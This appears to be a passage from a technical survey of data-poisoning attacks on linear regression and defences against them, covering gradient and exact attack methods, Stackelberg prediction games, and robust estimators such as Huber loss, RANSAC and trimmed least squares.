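In projected gradient ascent, the attacker computes the gradient, moves the data a short way along it, returns the data to the permitted set if they have left it, and refits the model. For a Frobenius budget, returning the data to the set means rescaling $\Delta$ to length $\rho$. If each feature has to stay between 0 and 1, it means replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The attacker repeats these steps until the clean error no longer rises appreciably.

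Jagielski and colleagues use this scheme for rows the attacker adds. They update one row at a time and search along the gradient for a good step length. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept each added row's label fixed, but a regression response is a number, so they update it together with the features. Each added row starts as a copy of a random training row, with its response $y$ (scaled to between 0 and 1) replaced by $1 - y$ or by that value rounded to 0 or 1.

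Their analysis of the gradient also suggested an attack that takes much less computation. It draws rows from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to whichever extreme increases the loss more. The attacker needs only rough statistics of the data and the ability to query the model, and doesn't have to compute a gradient.

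Gradient ascent stops at any point where no small change helps, which may be far from the best attack. In the example with a least-squares learner, the clean error is lowest when $\Delta = 0$, so the gradient there is zero and an attacker who starts from the untouched data never moves. A small ridge penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ makes the gradient nonzero but leads the attacker to a weaker attack. The starting slope is then 0.996, just below the clean least-squares slope of 1, so lowering it further increases the clean error. With a budget of 3, small steps lead to a slope of 0.55 and a clean squared error of 9.0, while the best attack reaches a slope of 2.51 and an error of 61. Shrinking both inputs by 1% before starting puts the slope above 1, and the same procedure then finds the better attack.

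An attacker can restart the search from many points but may still miss the best attack. The usual argument that gradient ascent finds a global maximum requires a concave objective, and here the objective has two separate peaks even in the simplest case.

The derivation also requires the learner's optimality condition to be smooth, which is true for ridge but not for the Lasso, whose penalty has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero. Solla and Royset develop a method for such bilevel problems. They smooth the part of the follower's objective that has kinks, add a small squared penalty so that the follower has a single best response, and gradually reduce both modifications. At each step they compute gradients at several random points near the current one, because a single gradient can be unreliable near a kink. They must solve the follower's problem again for each of these points. Under local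 conditions on the follower's problem, the method converges to stationary points of the original bilevel problem, so it too can end at a local optimum.

### Attacks on responses and attacks with one added row

If the attacker can change only the responses, the problem is much easier. Adding $\delta$ to $y$ moves the ridge coefficients by $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top\delta$, which is linear in $\delta$, so the clean error is quadratic in $\delta$. Maximising it over a ball is not a convex problem, but an eigenvalue decomposition leads to the global optimum.

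For least squares, the clean squared error rises by the squared length of the projection of $\delta$ onto the column space of $X$. With $\|\delta\| \le \rho_y$, the attacker does the most damage by choosing a $\delta$ of length $\rho_y$ in that space, which raises the error by exactly $\rho_y^2$. In the example, a response budget of 3 gives a slope of 0.4 or 1.6 and a clean squared error of 13. The same budget applied to the inputs gave an error of 65.8, because altered inputs also change the matrix that the learner inverts.

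A single added row has an exact solution too, at least for one kind of payoff. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, consider an attacker who wants to raise or lower one chosen coefficient. Such an attacker may want to mislead whoever interprets the model, for instance by making a relevant factor look unimportant or by reversing the sign of its effect. The attacker adds a row with inputs $x_0$ and response $y_0$, and the whole row, response included, may have length at most $\rho$. With $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}$, the least-squares coefficients change from $w$ to

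$$w + \frac{A x_0\,(y_0 - x_0^\top w)}{1 + x_0^\top A x_0} .$$

The attacker wants a row that has a large residual under the current model and enough influence on the fit. It has to split its budget between these two aims, because the influence comes from $x_0$ and most of the residual can come from $y_0$.

The change in a single coefficient is a ratio of two quadratic functions of $(x_0, y_0)$. Li and colleagues rescale the unknowns so that the denominator equals 1, which leaves a quadratic objective with one quadratic constraint. This problem is non-convex, but it can be solved as an eigenvalue problem with exactly one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The positive eigenvalue gives the largest achievable coefficient, the negative one gives the smallest, and their eigenvectors give the rows to add. Replacing $A$ by $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$ gives the solution for ridge regression.

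In the example, adding a row of length 3 can move the slope anywhere from 0.66 to 1.07. The attacker reaches the low end with an input of about 2.65 and a response of $-1.42$, and the high end with an input of 1.10 and a response of 2.79. The low end is more damaging, with a clean squared error of 6.82 against 4.13, the reverse of the result for altered inputs. An added row can't shrink or erase the existing rows, so it has to outweigh them. With a much larger budget, the best input approaches 5, the length of the existing input vector, and almost all of the budget goes into the response.

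Li and colleagues tested the method on 536 daily returns of the Istanbul stock exchange, which the model predicted from seven international indices. Their single row changed the chosen coefficient far more than the best of 10,000 random rows of the same length. It also moved some of the other coefficients considerably, which might reveal the attack.

They therefore add a term that penalises changes to the other coefficients. The objective becomes a ratio of polynomials of degree four, and they solve it through a sequence of semidefinite programmes, each a closer approximation than the last. In their experiments, the second or third approximation gave the global optimum. With a row of length 1, the attack could reduce the sixth coefficient to zero and leave the others unchanged. Projected gradient descent, averaged over 100 random starts, did about as well for rows shorter than 0.7. It did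 worse for longer rows because it tended to use the whole budget when the best attack did not.

### Changing the whole feature matrix

A stronger attacker can alter every entry of $X$. Li and colleagues restrict this attacker to rank-one perturbations, $\Delta = c\,d^\top$, where $c$ has one entry per row and $d$ has one entry per feature. Changing a single entry, row or feature is a special case, so the best rank-one attack does at least as much damage as any of these with the same Frobenius budget.

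The coefficient is a ratio of degree-four polynomials in $c$ and $d$, but with either vector fixed it is a ratio of quadratics in the other. The algorithm alternates between finding the best $c$ with $d$ fixed and the best $d$ with $c$ fixed. It solves each step to global optimality, but the sequence converges only to a critical point, where no small change improves the attack.

The analysis assumes that the budget is smaller than the smallest singular value of $X$. A rank-one perturbation of that size can make one feature an exact linear combination of the others, and the coefficient can grow without bound as the perturbation approaches this point. With a single feature, the smallest singular value is $\|x\|$, so the threshold matches the one in the closed formula.

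On the stock data, alternating optimisation found stronger attacks than projected gradient descent and needed far fewer iterations. The difference was largest when the budget was close to the threshold. The gradient method's results depended heavily on the step size, and the largest steps made it oscillate.

The restriction to rank one does cost the attacker something when there are several features. Put the row gradients from earlier into one matrix:

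$$G = r\,q^\top - (\hat X q)\,w^\top ,$$

where $r$ is the vector of residuals on the altered data. For an attack on one coefficient, $q$ is the corresponding column of $K^{-1}$. However many rows and features there are, $G$ has rank at most two. If the best perturbation uses the whole Frobenius budget and $G$ is not zero there, $\Delta$ must be a multiple of $G$, since otherwise the attacker could gain by turning it slightly. The best perturbation therefore also has rank at most two, and for a least-squares learner with several features it usually has rank exactly two.

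When the budget is small, a rank-one attacker can achieve at least 71% of the largest possible change in the coefficient, because the better of the two rank-one parts of $G$ has at least $1/\sqrt2$ of the norm of $G$. Since $G$ has two such parts, an easy extension would be to search over two pairs of vectors instead of one.

### Categories, and the search for a global optimum

Many data sets include categories, such as the neighbourhood of a house. A common encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Gradient steps would turn these entries into fractions, which do not correspond to any category.

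*Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose the categories directly. The attacker adds rows with fixed responses and picks their features to maximise the ridge model's error on the clean training data. Numerical features can take any value between 0 and 1, while each categorical feature must have exactly one entry equal to 1. The paper again replaces the ridge problem with its optimality condition. The result is a mixed-integer problem (some unknowns must be whole numbers) whose constraints contain products of up to three unknowns.

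The commercial solver Gurobi could find a certified optimum only with one added row and at most two features of each type. With three added rows, its solutions were no better than those from optimising the numerical features alone. For realistic data, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that alternates between the two types of feature.

The attacker first optimises the numerical features of the added rows in batches, keeping the other added rows in the training set. It then goes through the added rows one by one. For each row, it considers the set of categories with the largest coefficients, which raises the prediction as far as possible, and the set with the smallest, which lowers it as far as possible. It chooses whichever set puts the prediction further from the row's response, refits the ridge model, and keeps the change only if the clean error has risen. Finally, it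 optimises the numerical features again.

The tests compared the new attack with an earlier bilevel attack by Şuvak and colleagues, which changes only numerical features. The house-price data had 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, the health-care data had 3 and 38, and each training set had 300 rows. With all features included, the new attack raised the error on unseen house prices by 4% to 6% more than the earlier one, and the error on unseen health-care data by 1% to 4% more. These percentages exclude the damage done by the earlier attack, which was already strong. The new attack took less than twice as long as the earlier one.

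The gain depended strongly on the ridge penalty. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues had chosen the penalty by cross-validation on unpoisoned data. When they lowered it to 0.1, the gain on unseen house prices rose to between 11% and 31%. So a learner with a weak penalty is more vulnerable to an attacker who changes categories. The gain on the health-care data was surprisingly small, given that most of the features are categorical. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues take this as a sign that the heuristic works less well when there are few numerical features.

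### How far from the worst attack?

Any attack that a local method finds gives a lower limit on the worst possible damage. A learner who wants to know that a model is safe needs an upper limit, because a defence that survives a weak attack may fail against a stronger one. Global solvers produce upper limits by dividing the set of possible attacks into regions and bounding the damage in each. This requires finite bounds on every unknown, including the learner's coefficients.

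Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive such bounds from the singular values of the clean data, but their theorem uses the largest singular value while their proof uses the smallest, and neither version is always valid. Both can fail because the factor $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ is largest at $\sigma = \sqrt\lambda$. If the clean data have a singular value below $\sqrt\lambda$, added rows can raise it, and the coefficients can then exceed the supposed bound. For example, suppose the clean data are a single row with input 0.01 and response 0, the attacker adds a row with input 1 and response 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The formula limits the coefficient to about 0.02, but ridge regression with an intercept gives 0.33.

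For ridge without an intercept, a safe bound is $\|w\| \le \|y\|/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, the same limit as in the one-feature case. The attacks that the heuristic found are still valid despite the error, but a bound that is too tight can exclude stronger ones.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, seek upper limits on the damage to logistic regression, a related model that predicts the probability of one of two classes. The attacker again chooses the features of added rows whose labels are fixed. They rewrite the problem so that the only non-convex constraints involve products of two bounded unknowns, which global solvers can handle. On eight data sets, the solver found much tighter upper limits in the same time with the new form, but certifying that an attack is the worst possible remained difficult. Nobody has yet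 shown comparable results for ridge regression, where the optimality condition is simpler and the same approach might do better.

The theory goes further in one special case of linear regression. A database can use a regression line to predict where a number, called a key, stands in a sorted list. The input is the key and the response is its position. If an attacker inserts a key, every larger key moves up by one place, so one added row changes the responses of many others. The attacker wants the line to fit the full list, including the inserted keys, badly because prediction errors slow down searches.

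*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proves that the best single key to insert is always next to an existing one. As an inserted key moves through the gap between two existing keys, the error never rises and then falls, so its maximum is at one end of the gap. An attacker has to check only two positions per gap, so finding the best one overall takes time proportional to the number of keys.

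Inserting several keys one at a time, each in the best position, does not always give the best combination. For the list 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36, 39, this greedy method inserts 12 and then 10, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56. Inserting 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.60. Sato and colleagues also provide an upper limit on the error any attack can cause. In 3,000 cases small enough to solve exactly, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of the maximum error, and the upper limit was never more than 9.2% above it.

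These guarantees require a single feature and responses that are positions in a sorted list. They do not apply to ordinary regression, where the attacker can set the response of an added row independently of its inputs.

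## Can the game be solved exactly when the data provider wants particular predictions?

In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game, the learner publishes its coefficients $w$, and each data provider then alters its own inputs to move the model's prediction towards a desired value $z$. For example, an applicant for health insurance may distort answers on the form to get a low quote. This manipulation happens after publication, so it does not change the training rows.

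*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) assumes that the learner has paid to verify a small sample and knows, for each row, the true inputs $x_i$, the true response $y_i$ and the prediction $z_i$ that the provider wants. The learner can then work out how each provider would respond to any candidate $w$, and it chooses the $w$ with the smallest squared error after those responses. If both sides have squared losses and the provider's cost is quadratic, the learner can solve this problem exactly, even with tens of thousands of features.

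### The provider's best response

A provider with true input $x$ chooses the $\hat x$ that minimises $(w^\top\hat x - z)^2 + \gamma\|\hat x - x\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\gamma(\hat x - x) = (z - w^\top \hat x)\,w ,$$

so the provider moves its input along $w$, the direction that changes the prediction most for a given cost. Writing $\hat x = x + \tau w$ and solving for $\tau$ gives

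$$\hat x = x + \frac{z - w^\top x}{\gamma + \|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad w^\top \hat x = \frac{\gamma\,w^\top x + \|w\|^2 z}{\gamma + \|w\|^2} .$$

The prediction after manipulation is a weighted average of the prediction on the original inputs and the one the provider wants. The weight on the provider's desired prediction, $\|w\|^2/(\gamma + \|w\|^2)$, rises with the length of $w$, because larger coefficients let the provider shift the prediction with a smaller change to the inputs.

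In Brückner and Scheffer's general version, the provider may have any smooth convex loss. The best response still has the form $x + \tau w$, but $\tau$ solves an equation that usually has no closed solution. They keep one such equation per row as a constraint and use a standard solver, which finds a point where no small change helps. With squared loss the equation is linear in $\tau$, and the constraints disappear. The learner's problem becomes

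$$\min_w \; \sum_i \left( \frac{\gamma\,w^\top x_i + \|w\|^2 z_i}{\gamma + \|w\|^2} - y_i \right)^2 .$$

This problem has a single level but is not convex, as the two-row example shows. The inputs are $(3, 4)$, the responses are $(1.4, 5.2)$ and the least-squares slope is 1. Suppose both providers want a prediction of zero and $\gamma = 4.5$. Publishing a slope of $w$ then gives the same predictions as applying a slope of $4.5w/(4.5 + w^2)$ to the true inputs.

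| Published slope | Slope in effect | Squared error after manipulation | Squared error if providers report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 7.40 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 4.83 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 10.25 |
| 2.12 | 1.06 | 4.09 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 104 |

Slopes of 1.5 and 3 are both optimal for the learner, whose loss rises slightly between them. At 1.5, the providers cut their inputs by a third, to 2 and 2.67, and the predictions are 3 and 4, the same as if the learner had published the least-squares slope and everyone had told the truth. At 3, the providers cut their inputs by two thirds, and their penalty for manipulation is four times as large.

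Ridge regression can't find either solution. It can only shrink the slope below 1, and the learner here needs a steeper one, so the best ridge penalty is zero and the best ridge error is 4.83. If the providers turn out to be honest, a learner who published a slope of 1.5 has an error of 10.25, more than twice that of least squares (last column of the table).

### Why the least-squares game has an exact solution

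Bilevel problems are hard in general, and a non-convex objective usually leaves the learner with local solutions. This one has a hidden structure, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, bring out with a change of variables. Let $\alpha = \|w\|^2/\gamma$ and define

$$u = \frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad v = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1} .$$

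A line of algebra shows that $\|u\|^2 + v^2 = 1$, so every $w$ corresponds to a point on a sphere. Very long coefficient vectors lie near the pole $v = 1$, and $w = 0$ is the opposite pole. In these variables the vector of manipulated predictions is

$$\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}\,Xu + \frac{1+v}{2}\,z ,$$

where $z$ now holds the desired predictions for all rows. The fraction has gone, and the predictions are linear in $u$ and $v$. The learner therefore has an ordinary least-squares problem with one extra condition, that the solution lies on the unit sphere.

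A sphere is not a convex set, but this does little harm when the objective is quadratic. Collect $u$ and $v$ in a vector $r$ and write the squared error as $r^\top H r + 2g^\top r$ plus a constant. Adding $\mu(\|r\|^2 - 1)$ changes nothing on the sphere, where the bracket is zero. If $\mu$ is large enough that $H + \mu I$ has no negative eigenvalue, the new function is convex, and any point where its gradient vanishes is its minimum over the whole space. If that point also lies on the sphere, it must be the best point there. A point $r$ is therefore a global solution exactly when some number $\mu$ satisfies

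$$(H + \mu I)\,r = -g, \qquad H + \mu I \succeq 0, \qquad \|r\| = 1 ,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The equation on the left is the ridge formula in the new variables, with a penalty $\mu$ that can be negative. Finding the solution comes down to finding one number, much as the secular equation did for robust least squares.

In the example, the sphere is a circle. The slopes 1.5 and 3 correspond to points with the same $u$, about 0.943, and with $v = -1/3$ and $v = 1/3$. The two slopes tie because the desired predictions are zero, which makes the predictions depend only on $u$.

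### From dozens of conic problems to one linear system

Bishop and colleagues found the first exact method before anyone had noticed the sphere. They guess a value $q$ for the smallest achievable squared error and test whether any $w$ does better. Multiplying through by the squared denominator turns this test into minimising a quadratic function under one quadratic constraint, $\alpha = \|w\|^2$ up to scaling. A theorem called the S-lemma then converts this problem into a semidefinite programme, again by adding a multiple of the constraint until the function is convex. If some $w$ does better, the guess was too high; otherwise it was too low or exactly right. Bisection on $q$ starts with the interval from 0 to $\|y\|^2$, the error of a learner who publishes $w = 0$. In the example, this interval is 0 to 29, and 13 steps locate the answer, 4, to within 0.01.

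Each step requires solving a full semidefinite programme, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) counted about 30 such programmes per problem in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. They made the guess $q$ an unknown in the programme, so that solving one programme of almost the same size gives the answer. They then changed coordinates to make the large matrices in its constraint diagonal except for one row and column. This reduces the constraint to a list of simple ones and leaves a second-order cone programme, the type also used to compute robust least squares. Each interior-point step then takes time proportional to the number of features, rather than to the cube of that number as in the semidefinite version.

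Finding those coordinates requires an eigenvalue decomposition, which becomes the bottleneck when there are many features. The 2022 sphere formulation avoids it. Wang and colleagues solve the sphere problem with a Krylov method, which builds up the solution from repeated products of the data matrix with a vector. These products take little computation when most entries are zero. In theory, the running time for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries, apart from logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues also tried a Newton-type method that moves along the sphere, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the global solution and was slower than the Krylov method in their large tests.

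*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, an April 2026 preprint, uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The algorithm keeps two copies of the solution. It updates one by solving a linear system, rescales the other to unit length, and adjusts a correction vector that pulls the two together. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the algorithm factorises it once and reuses the result.

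The measured times, in seconds, come from synthetic data:

| Source | Rows × features | Nonzero entries | Bisection | Single semidefinite programme | Cone programme | Krylov | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,000 × 2,000 | all | 7,496 | 178 | 0.78 | | |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 5,000 × 10,000 | all | | | 94.5 | 1.56 | |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | | | 991 | 0.037 | |
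| *Low-Complexity Algorithm*, 2026 | 5,000 × 10,000 | all | | | 27.2 | 4.94 | 12.5 |
| *Low-Complexity Algorithm*, 2026 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | | | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| *Low-Complexity Algorithm*, 2026 | 90,000 × 30,000 | 0.01% | | | 490 | 2.78 | 8.97 |

The 2021 paper claims a speed-up of more than 20,000 times over bisection for the problem in the top row of the table. That figure excludes the eigenvalue decomposition, which took slightly longer than solving the cone programme. The table includes both, which gives a speed-up of about 9,700 times and cuts the computation from two hours to less than a second.

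The advantage of ADMM over the Krylov method is much less certain. On dense data, ADMM was faster in many of the preprint's tests, but the Krylov method was faster when the data had at least 4,000 features and half as many rows. On sparse data, ADMM was faster mainly when only 0.01% of the entries were nonzero, and even then it was slower on some of the largest problems. In the preprint, the Krylov solver took 1.35 seconds on a problem of the same size and sparsity as one it solved in 0.037 seconds in 2022. A slower computer can't explain the difference, because the cone programme ran almost three times faster in 2026 than in 2022. If the 2022 time is right, the Krylov method is faster than ADMM on this very sparse problem too.

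The preprint's proof of global optimality also has a gap. It shows that the ADMM iterates approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions, and concludes that such points are globally optimal. But global optimality also requires that $H + \mu I$ have no negative eigenvalue. In the two-row example, the slope of 2.12 satisfies the first-order conditions with $\mu \approx -1.6$, although it is a local maximum of the error between the two best slopes. With a penalty parameter of 5 and a correction vector of zero, an ADMM run that starts at the corresponding point on the circle stays there. Other starting points may well avoid this problem, and on the wine, building and insurance data the preprint's solutions matched the error of the cone programme to within 0.01%. A user can also check the eigenvalue condition once the algorithm stops.

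All of these solvers minimise the error on the verified sample, which is a poor guide to the error on new cases if the sample is small. According to *Low-Complexity Algorithm*, Li and Liu addressed this in 2024 by showing that the sphere solution has a bounded estimation error under probabilistic models of the data.

### How much accuracy does the game add over ridge?

Bishop and colleagues tested their method on the medical bills of 1,338 people, which ranged from \$1,000 to \$63,000. The model predicted each bill from features such as age, body mass index and smoking. Simulated applicants altered their inputs to get a prediction either \$100 or \$300 below their true bill. The researchers compared methods by ten-fold cross-validation over a range of manipulation costs, set by $\gamma$, and chose the ridge penalty for each value of $\gamma$ by grid search. When $\gamma$ exceeded 0.4, the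 game's solution was on average at least \$45 more accurate than ridge regression against applicants who wanted a \$100 reduction. When $\gamma$ exceeded 0.5, it was at least \$120 more accurate against those who wanted a \$300 reduction. The game's solution also beat Brückner and Scheffer's local method at every value of $\gamma$ tested, and the local method became erratic as $\gamma$ grew.

These gains arise partly because the simulation sets each applicant's target at the true bill minus a fixed amount, so the target nearly reveals the bill. The learner can exploit this by publishing very large coefficients, which let applicants move their predictions close to their targets with tiny changes to their features. Wang and colleagues use this limit in a proof, where the squared error approaches $\|z - y\|^2$ as $w$ grows. On the medical data, a learner with enormous coefficients would be wrong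 by almost exactly \$100 for every applicant who aims for \$100 below the true bill, regardless of that person's health.

The learner can do better still in the two-row example. If both providers want a prediction exactly 1 below the true response and $\gamma$ stays at 4.5, the best slope is about 14.9 and the squared error falls to 0.025, compared with 4 if nobody manipulates the data. The providers report inputs of about 0.09 and 0.36 instead of 3 and 4. These reports have little to do with the true inputs but encode the responses almost perfectly. An insurer could not expect a similar gain, because a real applicant doesn't know next year's medical bill exactly.

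The objection applies to some of the further comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran in 2021 more than to others. On 1,599 red wines with quality scores from 0 to 10, simulated producers wanted any score below a threshold (6 in one test, 8 in the other) raised to that threshold. When the threshold is 8, all wines that score below it have the same target, so their differences can't be inferred from the target. On 52,397 blog posts, the provider wanted the predicted number of comments lowered by 5 in one test and 10 in the other, but never below zero, so most of the answer can again be inferred from the target. The exact methods had the lowest average error in all four tests. The wine test with the higher threshold is the best evidence that anticipating the provider helps for the intended reason, but the size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper shows the errors only in charts.

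In all these experiments, the learner knew $\gamma$ and every provider responded exactly as modelled, so the experiments test the optimisation much more than the assumptions about how people behave. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may be unable to know in advance what providers want, and suggest learning this over time from past data.

### Several learners and one attacker

A spammer writes one template for many mail services. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, model this with several learners who publish their coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_k$ at the same time. An attacker sees all of them and chooses one altered data set to use against everyone. It minimises the sum of its squared distances from the desired predictions over all learners, plus $\gamma$ times the squared change. Its best response again has a closed form:

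$$\hat X = \Big(\gamma X + z\sum_j w_j^\top\Big)\Big(\gamma I + \sum_j w_j w_j^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$

Substituting this into each learner's loss removes the attacker and leaves a simultaneous game among the learners. If all $k$ learners publish the same $w$, the formula reduces to the earlier one with $\gamma/k$ in place of $\gamma$. The attacker now benefits from each change to the data through all $k$ learners, so it behaves as if the penalty on manipulation were divided by $k$.

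The learners also harm one another. In the example with desired predictions of zero and $\gamma = 4.5$, if two firms each publish the slope of 1.5 that was optimal for a single learner, the effective slope falls to 0.75 and each firm has a squared error of 5.56. One firm can cut its own error to 4.45 by raising its slope to 2.60, but the attacker then shrinks the inputs further and the other firm's error rises to 10.25. The other firm's best reply is an even steeper slope. If the slopes have no limit, this escalation never ends, and the game has no equilibrium in which each firm settles on one slope.

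Tong and colleagues restrict the coefficients to a bounded set and assume that only a fraction of future cases come from the attacker, which gives each learner a reason to remain accurate on honest data. They also replace each learner's loss on manipulated data with a simpler expression, the error it would suffer if the attacker had responded only to the other learners, plus a penalty:

$$\frac{\|z - y\|^2\,\|w_i\|^4}{\gamma^2} .$$

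The fourth power penalises large coefficients heavily, which stops the escalation. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium in which all learners choose the same coefficients, and it can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem. Tong and colleagues report that the resulting models withstand attacks much better than standard regularised regression.

The simpler expression can fall below the true loss because it leaves out a cross term, although they present it as an upper bound. In the example, if one learner publishes a slope of 0.8 and the other publishes zero, the first learner's squared error after manipulation is 6.24, which exceeds the supposed bound of 5.59. The equilibrium of the simplified game can still be a good choice, but the expression does not guarantee a limit on a learner's loss in the original game.

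### Providers who would accept several predictions

Because the cost is quadratic, the provider has exactly one best response in each of the games above, so the optimistic and pessimistic conventions agree. They would also agree if several responses were tied but all gave the same prediction, since the learner's error depends on the inputs only through $w^\top\hat x$.

The convention matters when a provider is equally happy with different predictions. Suppose an insurer publishes a slope of 1 and charges its lowest premium for any predicted cost up to 3.5. The applicant in the second row has a true input of 4 and a true cost of 5.2, and can misreport the input by up to 1 without penalty. Any report from 3 to 3.5 gets the lowest premium. The insurer's squared error is 2.89 if the applicant reports 3.5 and 4.84 if the applicant reports 3. An optimistic insurer plans for 2.89 and a pessimistic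 one for 4.84, so they may publish different slopes.

Benfield and colleagues proposed a pessimistic bilevel model for regression in 2025. Pessimistic models can represent thresholds and misreporting without a penalty, which the least-squares game excludes. But they have no single data-provider response to substitute into the learner's problem, so the game can no longer be reformulated as a problem on the sphere in the same way, and the guarantee of a global solution is lost.

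## What protects the learner when a few rows can be anything?

Robust least squares protects against changes of limited size, and an attacker who adds rows may face no such limit. Take the two-row example again, with inputs $(3, 4)$, responses $(1.4, 5.2)$ and $\lambda = 10.71$, the ridge penalty that matched a budget of 3. If the attacker adds one row with input 1 and response $-M$, the slope becomes

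$$w = \frac{25 - M}{36.71} .$$

The slope is 0.68 when $M = 0$, zero when $M = 25$ and $-26.6$ when $M = 1000$, and it keeps falling as $M$ grows. A larger penalty slows the fall but does not stop it, because for any fixed $\lambda$ the ridge coefficients are a linear function of the responses. The attacker can also make the slope fall faster by choosing the input. For large $M$, an input of about 6 moves the slope three times as fast as an input of 1.

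Fixing the budget $\rho$ instead of the penalty helps a little. In robust least squares with $\rho = 3$, the penalty rises as the residual grows, so under this attack the slope falls to zero at $M \approx 4.3$ and stays there, which keeps it bounded but makes the model useless. The protection also ends once the added input exceeds the budget. With an input of 4, the slope is roughly $-0.033M$ for large $M$.

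If the responses are bounded, the ridge weights are too, since $\|w\|$ cannot exceed $\|y\|/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. A learner who can reject impossible responses, such as a negative house price, should therefore do so before fitting.

### Breakdown point and leverage

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of rows an attacker must control to move the estimate arbitrarily far. One row is enough for least squares and ridge regression, so their breakdown point is $1/N$ for a data set of $N$ rows. The median of a list of numbers has a breakdown point of one half.

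The median also gives an outlier-resistant slope. For a line through the origin, the learner can take the median of the ratios $y_i/x_i$ from each row. With the added row the ratios are 0.47, 1.3 and $-M$, so the median is 0.47 however large $M$ is. For a line with an intercept, the Theil–Sen estimator takes the median of the slopes between every pair of rows. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the classical methods. A pair is clean only if both its rows are, so more than half of the pairs are clean only while $(1-\varepsilon)^2 > 1/2$, or $\varepsilon$ is below about 29%.

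No estimator that follows the data can have a breakdown point much above one half, because an attacker with half the rows can build a second data set along a different line, and the learner cannot tell which half is unpoisoned. A high breakdown point does not imply accuracy, since a learner who always answers zero never breaks down.

Leverage measures how strongly a row pulls the fit towards itself. For least squares, the leverage of row $i$ is

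$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i ,$$

which is the change in the prediction for row $i$ when its own response rises by 1. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. The two rows of the example have leverages of $9/25 = 0.36$ and $16/25 = 0.64$. An added row with input $t$ has leverage $t^2/(25+t^2)$, which is 0.04 for an input of 1 and 0.998 for an input of 100.

A poisoned row with high leverage $h$ can have a small residual, because its residual after the fit is only $1 - h$ times its distance from the line that the other rows would have produced. If the attacker adds a row with input 100 and response $-100$, the least-squares slope drops from 1 to $-0.995$. The poisoned row then has a residual of size 0.5, while the honest rows have residuals of 4.4 and 9.2, so a learner who deleted the worst-fitting row would delete an honest one.

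### Huber's loss limits residuals but not inputs

Jagielski and colleagues describe Huber's method as a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. If the change happens at a residual of size $k$, the fitted coefficients satisfy

$$\sum_i \psi(r_i)\,x_i = 0, \qquad \psi(r) = \max(-k, \min(k, r)) .$$

Least squares has the same condition with $r_i$ in place of $\psi(r_i)$. Huber's loss caps the first factor in each term at $k$, so a row contributes at most $k$ times its input, however extreme its response.

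With $k = 2$, the row with input 1 and response $-M$ contributes $-2$ to the first-order condition once the size of its residual exceeds the cap. The condition becomes $25 - 25w - 2 = 0$, so the slope is 0.92 for every $M$ above 1.08. Huber's loss therefore protects the learner well against this attack.

The cap does not limit the second factor, $x_i$. The honest rows can contribute at most $2 \times (3 + 4) = 14$. A poisoned row with input 100 balances them with a residual of 0.14, so the line must pass within 0.14 of the poisoned point. For the row with input 100 and response $-100$, Huber's slope is $-0.9986$, slightly closer to the attacker's target than the least-squares slope. Any added input above 7, the sum of the honest inputs, lets the attacker choose the slope almost freely. So when the attacker controls the inputs, Huber regression has the same breakdown point as least squares.

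RANSAC, another classical method, fits models to random subsets of the rows and rejects a model if too many rows lie far from it. It depends on drawing a subset with no poisoned rows. If 20% of the rows are poisoned, a subset of 2 rows is clean with probability 0.64, but a subset of 25 rows is clean with probability of about 0.004. Jagielski and colleagues object more generally to methods designed for accidental errors, because an attacker can create rows that resemble the clean data but all push the fit the same way, and such rows may not look like outliers.

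### Trimmed least squares

A more direct defence is to leave the suspicious rows out. Suppose there are $n$ clean rows and the attacker has added $p$ more. Trimmed least squares chooses the coefficients and a set $S$ of $n$ rows together:

$$\min_{w,\,S} \; \sum_{i \in S} (y_i - x_i^\top w)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| = n .$$

The min-min approach of classical robust statistics chooses the set of rows to keep and the regression fit that together give the smallest error. Searching all possible sets is feasible only for tiny samples. With 100 clean and 20 added rows, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose which 100 to keep.

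Jagielski and colleagues propose an algorithm called TRIM, which alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Pick $n$ rows at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every row, including those left out, and keep the $n$ rows with the smallest.
3. Refit the model to the rows just kept.
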